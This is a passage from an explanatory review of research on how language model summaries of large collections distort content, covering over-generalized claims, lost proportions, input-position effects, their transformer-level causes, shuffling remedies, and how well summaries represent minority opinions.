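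The models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect was uncertain, and tended to choose a more definite answer. This inflates findings by presenting tentative ones as established. Asking the models to grade the quality of each study didn't fix their trouble with weak or conflicting evidence.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had models from 2025 write conclusions in their own words for 81 published meta-analyses. The models were given the abstracts of the studies behind each one, usually about 11. Three models, one of which was also being tested, scored the results against the published conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 3.17 out of 5, but it scored 2.90 when it had only the title of the meta-analysis and worked through the question in steps. Most of its score didn't depend on reading the studies, which is the same problem as with GPT-4 and famous films.

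Ha and colleagues also reversed the factual claims in every abstract. Scores fell to about 1 because the models wrote conclusions that followed the reversed abstracts. Ha and colleagues consider this a dangerous failure to reject false evidence, and for a doctor it would be. For someone who wants to know what a collection contains, it is mildly reassuring, since the models' background knowledge didn't override the text. But the test is crude, because DeYoung and colleagues had already found that models respond to large changes but miss smaller ones. Neither medical study gradually changed the mix of findings, so neither shows whether newer models are better at picking up small changes.

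Some of the distortion may begin when a model summarizes a single text, before any aggregation. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or old models on summarizing individual product reviews and news interviews. GPT-4o-mini judged that, on average, 22% of the summaries differed in sentiment from the original. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. A system that summarizes each item before merging could build up a bias this way, although current models may well do better on such short texts.

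### When the numbers disappear

A summary can also lose proportions through its wording, as when "75% of guests complained about noise" becomes "guests complain about noise". This matters even more when a model merges summaries. Suppose that 38 of the 50 guests in one batch complained about noise, and 2 of the 50 in another. If the two summaries include those numbers, the model can work out that 40% of all the guests complained. If both read "guests complain about noise", the complaint seems equally common in both batches, and the model can't correct this from the summaries alone. Even "many" and "a few" would have preserved the difference.

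Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models make this kind of change. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of scientific abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Each summary covered only one paper, but a study's results usually describe a collection of people.

The researchers looked for three ways a model could broaden a claim. It could replace a statement about a specific or quantified group with a generic, a bare generalization like the earlier one about mosquitoes. It could change the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment was effective" became "the treatment is effective". Or it could turn a finding into a recommendation. They counted a text as generalized if it contained any of these changes. They checked only whether the broader claim went beyond the source,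 not whether it was true.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of containing a generalized claim were twice as high for a summary as for the original. For the newer models, the researchers focused on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized claim. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
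| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The paper's headline range for the three worst models, 26% to 73%, is what remains after subtracting the original 20. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers tested only with the plain request, produced 40. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but a test on 100 texts could miss a moderate effect.

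The strangest result is in the second column, where telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may backfire, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they didn't test this. The interval is wide, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite effect. The safest conclusion is that a general request for accuracy doesn't prevent this error, so users who want proportions should probably ask for them.

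Most of the changes broadened the claims. In response to the plain request, Llama 3.3 broadened the claims of 71 abstracts and narrowed those of 2, while ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 and narrowed 3. In the older models, the most frequent change was from a quantified or specific claim to a generic one. GPT-4 Turbo made that change in 51 of 200 summaries and the opposite change in 17. However, most of the paper's examples drop a reference to the people studied, and none drops a figure such as 75%. The study is therefore strong evidence that models drop limits on claims, but weaker evidence that they drop stated proportions.

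### Were the baselines too narrow?

The paper's comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Both the paper and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describe this as nearly five times as likely, but a ratio of odds isn't a ratio of probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries had contained such a claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did.

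Grawitch's essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science* objects that the study counted a difference in genre as an error, because both baselines were unusually cautious. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most tightly worded scientific writing, and a digest for clinicians is a special kind of summary. It adds that scientists generalize freely in their discussion sections, and that readers expect some interpretation in a summary.

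Some of the paper's other results count against this explanation. The researchers also compared the models' summaries with the full articles, which normally include discussion sections, and the gap didn't shrink. The odds of a generalized claim were 6.72 times as high in the summaries as in the articles. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles, so condensing a paper doesn't require broadening its claims. And if the genre of summaries were the explanation, it should have affected the Claude models about as much as Llama.

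However, the objection is right about the human comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices and marketing departments might exaggerate much more than the digest's experts, and they didn't test summaries by such writers. They also didn't show that the broader claims were unwarranted. A present-tense statement that a vaccine is safe may be reasonable given what else is known about it. That defence is less convincing for a collection of reviews or transcripts, because someone who asks what happened in 1,000 runs wants to know about those runs, and there usually isn't a wider literature to justify a claim like "the agent deletes files".

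Abstracts may also become harder to use as a baseline in future studies. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. This is only a correlation, but if models now help write abstracts, comparing a model's summary with its source abstract will understate how much caution has been lost overall.

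There is little evidence about newer models, and it is mixed. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalizations didn't reliably appear, though he calls this an anecdote. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two models how best to report a statistically significant finding about a treatment. Only 6% of the people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clear and confident. DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched the people's. The result suggests that the preference for sweeping statements didn't end with the models of early 2025, although the task was to choose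 between four sentences rather than write a summary.

The same study measured how wording affects readers. Respondents rated how widely 18 research findings applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to everyone. Putting a finding in the past tense lowered its rating by 0.36 points compared with the generic version, and hedging it lowered the rating by 0.30. These effects are modest, and Peters and colleagues didn't test words like "many" or ask anyone to estimate a percentage. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek also rated the generic versions as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively. If that carries over to summarizing, a model that merges other models' summaries may interpret an unqualified sentence even more broadly than a person would.

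## Experiments that reorder the input

DeYoung and colleagues showed that shuffling reviews changes the sentiment of a summary, but they did not show which positions a model favours. To find that out, researchers put the same items in several orders and compare how much each item influences the summary from each position. Only the order changes, so a consistent difference between orders has to come from position.

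Reordering the reviews shows that order matters only if it changes the summaries consistently. Models choose their words partly at random, so two summaries of the same reviews in the same order will differ a little. Comparing one summary from before a shuffle with one from after it therefore proves almost nothing. Researchers either switch off most of this randomness or average over many inputs.

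### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) drew wide attention to position effects. The researchers gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers moved it step by step from the start of the input to the end. Models generally answered best when that passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the passage's position, and in the worst positions it fell below the 56.1% that the model scored with no passages.

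Not all tests have found a U-shape. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input and that, in long inputs, they often did better with text from the middle than from the start.

The problem has since shrunk on this kind of question. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 passages, 500 questions in each of four languages, and five positions for the answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between its best and worst positions in English, and by at most 2.7 points in the other languages. Two DeepSeek models were even less sensitive to position when they reasoned at length before answering. A gap of two points may be mostly due to chance, because the best and worst of five measurements will differ somewhat even if position has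 no effect.

Part of the improvement may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues filled the rest of the input with randomly chosen passages, whereas Liu and colleagues used passages that a search system had rated as highly relevant to the question. Position still matters on some other tasks. GPT-5.2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Chinese varied by 20.8 points depending on whether the right answer was option A, B, C or D.

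Summarizing also differs from finding one fact. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, nearly every review is relevant to the summary, and the model has to leave most of them out or combine them into general statements. A review's position in the input could affect those choices even if the model can find any single review when asked.

### Summaries of reordered documents

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether summaries show the same pattern. A separate model scored each summary sentence against every source document and kept the highest score. As with other sentence-by-sentence checks, a summary based entirely on the first document could score 100%.

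When the documents were in their original order, summaries for several of the six datasets were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last. But two of those datasets consist of scientific papers split into sections, and the middle sections of a paper may be harder to summarize.

Reordering can separate the two explanations. Wan and colleagues ranked the documents in each input by their similarity to a reference summary, and treated the most similar ones as the most important. GPT-4o then summarized the documents with the important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end. These are the faithfulness scores, in percent:

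| Input | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Research abstracts | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that models are less faithful when important documents are in the middle. The table supports this only weakly, because the middle was the worst place in two datasets and the best in two others. Their average change is largest for the middle, but that average ignores whether faithfulness rose or fell.

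The largest effect is in SummHay, where the score was 21.9 points higher when the important documents came last than when they came first. Each SummHay input has 100 documents and about 88,000 words, so it is the closest of the five to the large collections that people ask models to summarize.

In the same study, GPT-4o read all the documents and judged whether a summary was faithful to them. Reordering the documents changed its accuracy, measured against human judgments, by up to 7.8 points. A judge that reads the whole input can therefore add its own position effect. The scores in the table avoid this because they come from a smaller model that checks one document at a time.

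Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, used a cleaner design on a smaller scale. Ma collected 120 news articles about abortion and grouped them into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, all similar in length. Ma instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to represent all sides fairly and had it summarize each set in all six possible orders, so each article appeared twice in each position.

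Ma then measured how similar each summary was to each of its three articles. On BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meanings of words, summaries were on average more similar to an article when it came first. Whether an article came second or third made no detectable difference. The other two measures, of shared wording and factual support, showed no statistically significant effect.

An effect can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as large, and still be small. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in BERTScore for the supportive and neutral articles, and about 4% for the opposed ones. Suppose one summary is generated with the supportive article first in the input and another with it second. Ma's statistics imply that the first summary would be more similar to the supportive article about two times in three, compared with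 one time in two if position had no effect.

So Gemini did favour the first article, but only moderately, and the effect on a reader is hard to judge. Ma suggests that the model picks up the first article's vocabulary and line of argument. It could do that without giving the article more space.

If the summaries do favour the first article, they inflate whichever view comes first. This is more serious when the order follows some property of the items. Ma cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could make summaries favour the group that came first.

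### Novels and clause matching

Reordering a novel would change its story, so in *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared models' summaries of novels with human-written plot summaries from Wikipedia. Nine models summarized 150 novels, and another model matched each sentence in both sets of summaries to the chapters it described.

Sentences in the Wikipedia summaries referred on average to position 0.54 in the book, where 0 is the first chapter and 1 is the last. The average for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.57, which is about one chapter later in a novel of 32 chapters, the average length in the study. Llama 4 Scout's average was earlier, at 0.49. The averages don't show that GPT 5.4's summaries had a noticeable spike in references to the very end of the book.

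Some of the extra emphasis on endings may be reasonable, because an ending usually matters more to a novel than any one review does to a collection. But the models emphasized endings more when they had the full text (0.57 on average) than when they had only the title and author (0.53). This suggests that something about reading a long input, and not just prior knowledge of the plot, increased the emphasis on the end.

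*The Sum of All Summaries* (Ai, Thronson and colleagues, 2026) presents PropAlign, a method that gives a model a summary and its source document, split into clauses, and asks which clauses contributed to the summary. The researchers compared the answers of GPT-5.6-terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen-3.8-27B with those of human annotators. They expected a lost-in-the-middle effect, but the models' errors were concentrated in the first third of the documents. Claude and Qwen each made over 15% of their errors in the first tenth, while GPT's errors were more evenly spread. Most of the errors near the start were clauses the models missed.

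This result is weak evidence about summarizing, though it looks like the opposite of primacy. The models didn't write summaries, the documents averaged only about 1,000 words, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. The result is also a share of errors rather than an error rate, so it could be high for a document's opening simply because summaries often draw heavily on the opening, which leaves more there to miss. If the first tenth of a document contained 20% of the relevant clauses and 15% of the missed ones, the model would be doing better there than elsewhere.

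### Why the results differ

Input length explains the differences best. In Wan and colleagues' work, summaries of the shortest inputs, sets of research abstracts totaling about 800 words, were most faithful to the start. The U-shape was clearer in inputs of a few thousand words, and in SummHay the end did best. Ma found primacy in inputs of at most about 5,000 words, while Hicke and colleagues found extra weight on the endings of novels that averaged 147,000 tokens. The pattern is suggestive, but these studies differ in many other ways. The missed openings in PropAlign also don't fit it, because they came from short documents.

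The effect of order may also depend on the type of input. Rearranging the sections of scientific and medical papers changed GPT-4o's faithfulness by at most 2.1 points from the original order, and with about 100 papers per dataset, changes that small could be chance. For the three collections of separate documents, the largest changes were 3.2, 8.0 and 11.1 points. Position may have more influence on a summary of reviews because reviews lack the headings and abstract that indicate what matters in a paper, wherever they appear.

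Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ma's three measures produced different results for the same 240 summaries. Faithfulness also differs from coverage, which is whether, and how fully, an item's content appears in the summary. A model could write at length about the middle of a collection but invent details, or describe it accurately in half a sentence. Coverage is the better guide to whether a summary is representative. Wan and colleagues also measured coverage, with the documents in their original order, and found it was either U-shaped or highest at the start.

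It's less clear how much newer models have improved. They find single facts almost equally well anywhere in a short input, but GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the endings of novels at least as much as the smaller models did. The reordering experiments on summaries used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the leading models of late 2026.

### Where position effects come from

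Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Models that generate text normally use a causal mask, which limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. Tokens near the start of the input can therefore influence more tokens than those near the end can.

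Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed how this adds up over many layers. A late token draws on the first token directly, and also indirectly through the tokens in between, which have already absorbed some of the first token's information. Suppose there are three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it. After one layer, the last token is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each, but the middle token is now half made up of the first token, and the last token is a third made up of it. The first token's share is now

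1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) ≈ 61%

The table shows how much each token contributes to the last one:

| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers, each token keeping half of its content | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu and colleagues prove that if a model has only attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

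Positional encodings, which give the model information about word order, can pull the other way. In one simple type, the weight of a token falls by a factor of e^(−m) for every token of distance, where m sets the strength of the decay. Each layer then favours nearby text, while stacking the layers favours the start. In a model with t layers, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token is about

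x* = t / (e^m − 1)

tokens back. With 32 layers and m = 0.01, that is about 3,200 tokens. Adding layers moves this point towards the start of the text, and a stronger decay moves it towards the end. Many models use rotary encodings, which have a much weaker decay.

These two forces still don't explain why real models, which have many layers, don't fix almost entirely on the first token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point to residual connections, which make each layer add new information to a token instead of replacing what was there. The most recent tokens therefore keep more of their own content. The last row of the table is a simple example, in which each token keeps half of its content in every layer and mixes the other half. The result is U-shaped even with only three tokens and two layers. The researchers compared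 each token's predicted and measured influence in 30 combinations of models and datasets. Including residual connections in the prediction cut the average Wasserstein distance between the two from 0.62 to 0.09.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates that the causal mask and residual connections produce a U-shape before a model is trained. That seems to conflict with an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained very small models to find the right one of eight items. A U-shape appeared only when the right answers in the training data were at the two ends. The results are compatible if a model's design gives it a tendency that training can strengthen or cancel. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) supports this by showing that a small model became much better at using the middle of a long text after training on questions whose answers could be anywhere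 in the text.

Models may also rely on openings because they learned to summarize from texts that put the main point first, such as news stories and abstracts. The experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that patterns in training data can create position effects, but it used artificial data, so it doesn't show that real models came to prefer openings by training on news stories. Such training also wouldn't explain why some models favour the end of long inputs.

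These theories apply only indirectly to a summary of 1,000 reviews, because they describe how much each token influences the next word, not how much space each review gets in the summary. In a real prompt, the first tokens usually belong to the instructions, not to the first review. GPT-5.2's small gap on the question-answering test also suggests that training can overcome most of the tendency, at least for finding a single fact.

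### What shuffling can and cannot fix

Shuffling a collection gives every item the same chance of landing in a favoured position. Suppose that a model gives the item in position k a weight of w_k, and that the weights add up to 1. Averaged over all possible orders, each of the n items then has a weight of

(1/n) Σ w_k = 1/n

This is its fair share, whichever positions the model favours.

The order of the input can make a rare event take up too much or too little of a summary. Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which describe serious incidents, and bases half of its summary on the first 50 transcripts and half on the other 950. If the transcripts are in date order and all 20 incidents are in the first 50, the incidents will get 20% of the weight instead of 2%. If they all come at the end, they will get about 1%. Shuffling the transcripts once may not fix this, because too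 many or too few of the incidents can still land in the first 50 by chance.

Shuffling the input randomly replaces a systematic error with a random one. The incidents' share averages 2% across shuffles, but about a third of shuffles will put no incidents among the first 50, and their share will again be about 1%. About one shuffle in 14 will put three or more there, and their share will be nearly 4% or more.

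Averaging a model's answers over several random orders of the input reduces the random error caused by order. For example, averaging estimates of the share of serious incidents from ten random orders should reduce that error by about two-thirds. *Hearing the Order* (2025) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions, where averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the options consistently reduces position bias but requires more computation.

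Prose summaries are harder to average across orders. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the same documents in different orders and then merge the summaries, but the results were less faithful than a single summary from a plain prompt. It is safer to compare the summaries without merging them. Position probably explains a complaint that appears only when the reviews mentioning it come early, but not one that appears in nine out of ten summaries regardless of order. Summarizing a few of the orders more than once helps show how much the summaries vary by chance.

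Shuffling can make a summary less representative when software splits the collection into chunks. In the earlier example, a random order put serious incidents in about 13 of the 20 chunks, so a model that mentioned every incident made them look typical. If the incidents all happened on one day, date order might put them in a single chunk, and only that chunk's summary would mention them.

Sometimes the order is part of the content. If an agent's errors became more frequent over a month, shuffling the transcripts will hide the trend unless each one has a date. The steps within a transcript also have to stay in order, so shuffling can't correct a model that gives too little weight to the middle of a long transcript.

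Shuffling also doesn't address errors that occur regardless of position. If a model gives too much space to a mention of a deleted database wherever it appears in the input, or leaves out every complaint that only one person made, its summaries of ten different orders can all be wrong in the same way.

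## Summaries of public opinion and minority views

Omitting minority views matters most when the collection is public opinion, because officials may read the summary instead of the comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses the DeliberationBank dataset to test how well summaries capture individual people's views.

### The DeliberationBank study

The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, with 300 people answering each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

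Five models summarized samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then rated the 750 summaries, with six people rating each one. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

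The researchers used 3,600 of these judgements to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the marks. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and outputs four scores between 0 and 1. A mark of 1 corresponds to a score of 0.25 and a mark of 5 to 0.75, because the comparisons use a wider range. One point on the raters' scale therefore equals 0.125 on the model's.

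The researchers tested 18 models on sets of 10 to 300 opinions and used this judge to score each summary against every opinion in its set. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini, a difference of only about 0.6 points on the raters' scale.

Scores rose as the sets grew from 10 to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to use larger sets. But a hundred opinions probably contain most of the common arguments, and the next two hundred mostly repeat them. The extra opinions matter more for rare views. A view that 1% of people hold has a 63% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100, and a 95% chance in a sample of 300.

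An average score, like total variation distance, barely changes when a summary leaves out a rare view. If 20 of 1,000 people lower their rating of how well the summary reflects their views from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.08.

The prompt may also have affected the results. It was for an overall summary and didn't mention minority views. It also included instructions to leave out the number of comments and give any statistics as percentages. None of the four marks measures the accuracy of those percentages.

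### Two kinds of minority

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions to test whether summaries captured some people's views less well than others'. The questions were whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country and how AI had changed people's lives.

They asked the participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and treated everyone who said yes as a self-described minority. They also looked for statistical outliers. Software converted the opinions into embeddings and grouped them, by stance for tariffs and by topic for AI. Within each group, it compared each opinion with its 20 nearest neighbours:

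outlier score = average density around the neighbours ÷ density around the opinion

An opinion in the middle of a cluster scores about 1, and one whose neighbours are packed twice as tightly as it is scores 2. For opinions on tariffs, the researchers counted the highest-scoring 10% of each stance group as outliers.

The table shows how much lower each group scored than everyone else on how well the summaries reflected their opinions.

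| Group | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistical outliers | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random group of the same size as the outliers | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The largest gap is about two-thirds of a point on the raters' scale, and the others are a third of a point or less. The random groups show that a group's size alone doesn't produce such gaps. When the researchers looked for outliers in all ten original questions, all 18 models had an average gap between 0.031 and 0.040. This is evidence of fairly mild dropping.

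The two definitions pick out almost entirely different people. One self-described minority member wasn't sure whether tariffs would help or harm and wanted more data, which is a common response. Another self-described member valued AI as a judgement-free place to talk about PTSD. The outliers included someone who thought tariffs help restart conversations about race and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, neither of whom considered their opinion unusual.

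Under 10% of the people who met either definition met both. The paper's figures seem to imply that, of the 1,000 people asked about tariffs, about 110 said they were in the minority, 108 were outliers, and 18 were both. Chance would put about 12 people in both groups, so a person's sense of being in the minority was only weakly related to whether their text was unusual.

More importantly, neither definition identifies people whose position was rare in the collection. The self-described minorities were comparing themselves with the whole country, and some may have been wrong. The outlier method labels a tenth of each stance group as the minority, however small the group is. If only 50 of the 1,000 people had supported tariffs, the method would have counted about 45 of them as part of the majority. A more direct test would compare the scores of supporters and opponents, whose stances the researchers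 had already recorded.

### Reliability of the judge

DeliberationJudge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings overall, and 0.47 on how well a summary reflected a person's opinion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models the researchers tried without extra training, reached about 0.20. But even a correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings.

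Some of the rest is probably noise in the scores. Random errors mostly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of opinions, so a gap of 0.03 can be real even if individual scores are unreliable.

Systematic errors in the judge's scores don't cancel out. The judge might give low scores to odd or hesitant opinions however well a summary captures them, and both minorities would then score lower even if the summary were perfect. Comparing them with the random groups can't rule this out, because those groups contain no more odd or hesitant text than the rest of the collection.

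The judge also agreed less with people on unfamiliar subjects. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation between its marks and people's marks for how well a summary reflected their opinion fell to 0.20. It is also uncertain whether the judge ranks models correctly. On the same mark, its ranking of the five models that people had rated had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking, but with so few models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in six.

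### Order of the comments

The paper's introduction lists order bias among the problems the study found, but its analysis reports no meaningful sensitivity to order. At least one later paper, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), cites the study as evidence that order matters.

The appendix supports the paper's analysis but not its introduction. The researchers had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarize the first 500 comments on each of the two questions, and then all 1,000. They plotted the comments' average score by position, in groups of twenty. The curves rose and fell with no consistent trend.

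This is only weak evidence that order has no effect. The appendix doesn't describe moving the same comments to different positions, so differences between the comments could hide a position effect. And if many people share an opinion, a summary can capture it wherever any one of their comments appears in the list.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open-weight models summarize sets of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, with the articles arranged in four different orders. They found that order had no significant effect on the quality or political balance of the summaries. Ma, however, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash moderately favoured the first of three articles. Ma compared summaries with individual articles, so that experiment may have detected an effect that overall balance scores miss.

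### Coverage of reviews, tweets and news

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, estimated coverage automatically rather than by asking people how well represented they felt. They tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on sets of 8 product reviews, 20 or 30 tweets, or 4 to 8 news articles. They split each summary into simple claims and used a smaller model to estimate the probability that each document supported each claim. A document's coverage is its average probability across the summary's claims.

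Their first measure, Equal Coverage, compares groups of documents within one collection:

EC = (1/K) Σ |c − cₖ|

Here K is the number of groups, c is the average coverage of all documents, and cₖ is the average coverage of group k. A score of 0 means every group has the same coverage.

Suppose a hotel has twelve reviews. Four praise the view, four praise the breakfast, and the other four complain about noise, dirt, the price and the parking, one each. A summary with one sentence for each of these six points covers every review equally, with one sentence in six, so it scores 0. If the summary mentions only the view and the breakfast, average coverage is 1/2 for the positive reviews, 0 for the negative ones and 1/3 overall. The score is then

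½ (|1/3 − 1/2| + |1/3 − 0|) = 0.25

The fair summary in this example gives four of its six sentences to the negative reviews, although they are a third of the collection. Strict proportionality would give them two sentences and leave four for the view and the breakfast, so the summary would repeat itself. Li and colleagues consider this a flaw in proportional standards, because summarizing people who agree with each other takes less space than summarizing people who all say different things.

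The second measure, Coverage Parity, shows whether a system's summaries consistently favour or neglect the same group across many collections. Suppose one hotel's summary gives negative reviews 0.1 more coverage than average, another's gives them 0.1 less, and both hotels have the same number of negative reviews. The differences cancel out, and Coverage Parity for negative reviews is 0. If both summaries gave them 0.1 more coverage than average, it would be 0.1. A system can therefore have perfect Coverage Parity even if each of its summaries is lopsided.

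All 13 models tilted slightly towards negative product reviews. Their Coverage Parity ranged from 0.008 to 0.022, compared with 0.008 for randomly chosen sentences and 0.141 for sentences chosen to be as lopsided as possible. The political tilt depended on the type of text. Among tweets, all 13 models over-represented left-leaning ones the most, while among news articles, ten models over-represented right-leaning ones the most.

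Most models also gave extra coverage to whichever sentiment was more common in a set of reviews. Li and colleagues report details for six models. When most reviews were negative, coverage of the positive ones was 0.034 to 0.077 below average. When most were positive, coverage of the negative ones ranged from 0.049 below average to 0.019 above it. In five of the six models, positive reviews lost more coverage from being in the minority than negative reviews did.

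A summary that covers nobody gets a perfect Equal Coverage score because it neglects every group equally. This may be why sentences picked at random did at least as well as every model on all five datasets, since a random sentence often covers little besides its own source. In a small human check, annotators rated 25 summaries on which Equal Coverage and a proportional measure disagreed, and their ratings matched Equal Coverage for 17 of them.

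### How much space should a minority view get?

Suppose 100 people comment on a proposed cycle lane, 90 in favour and 10 against. A summarizer could reasonably treat the opponents in at least three ways.

A summary could give minority views space in proportion to how common they are, so that a view found in 10% of the input gets 10% of the summary. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, use this standard, under which a 50/50 summary of a 70/30 input is unfair. The best argument for it is that readers often have no other clue to how common a view is. It also stops whoever writes the summary from giving extra space to the opinions they find interesting.

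A summary can also show how common a view is through its wording, such as "a minority of residents", and not only through the space it gives the view. Huang, Fayek and Zhang try to account for this by giving half weight to sentences that contain the words "the minority". In the cycle lane example, a summary with one sentence for each side would then count as a 67/33 split, which is still far from 90/10 even though no reader would think the sides were equal.

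The opponents could instead get as much space as the supporters. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) bases this standard on the idea that groups whose contributions are equally good deserve equal exposure. Equal space suits a reader who has to decide about the lane and wants the best case for each side, because ten people may have as good an argument as ninety.

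Giving each view equal space can create false balance. The result also depends on how someone divides up the opinions. If the summary treats supporters as one group but separates opponents who worry about parking from opponents who worry about deliveries, the opponents get two-thirds of the space, whatever their numbers. Under the proportional standard, splitting a group doesn't change its total space.

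The third option is to describe the objection once, clearly, and state that 10% of the comments made it. This separates how common a view is from how much explanation it needs. It also fits public consultations in the United States, where people submit "data, views, or arguments" and agencies are legally required to answer the significant ones, as *DOCKET* (2026) explains. An agency must answer a significant objection even if only one person raised it.

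This option depends on getting the number right, and models often get it wrong when they read a large collection in one go. Even a correct number describes only the people who commented. Thakur and colleagues warn that people with strong experiences write reviews more often than others, so a summary that matches the proportions in the reviews can seem more authoritative than it is.

These three summaries of the cycle lane comments each meet only one of the standards:

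| Summary | Proportional space | Equal space | One mention with its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine sentences for, one against, no figures | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Five sentences for, five against, no figures | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The 90/10 split, then two sentences of reasons for and one against | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first summary would meet two standards if it included the figures. But a summary can give the sides both proportional and equal space only if they are the same size.

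Dash and colleagues found such conflicts when they tested older programs that summarize tweets by selecting some of them. In one collection about the #MeToo movement, women had written 56% of the tweets. One program's summary contained 27 tweets by women and 23 by men, which was too few by women to be proportional and too few by men to be equal. The summary passed a looser test that US regulators use for hiring, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Dash and colleagues don't recommend any one standard, since different uses may need different ones.

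Huang, Maab and Yamagishi found the same conflict in newer models. They scored the models' news summaries on how equally they represented the political sides and on how closely they matched the input, and doing well on one measure meant doing worse on the other.

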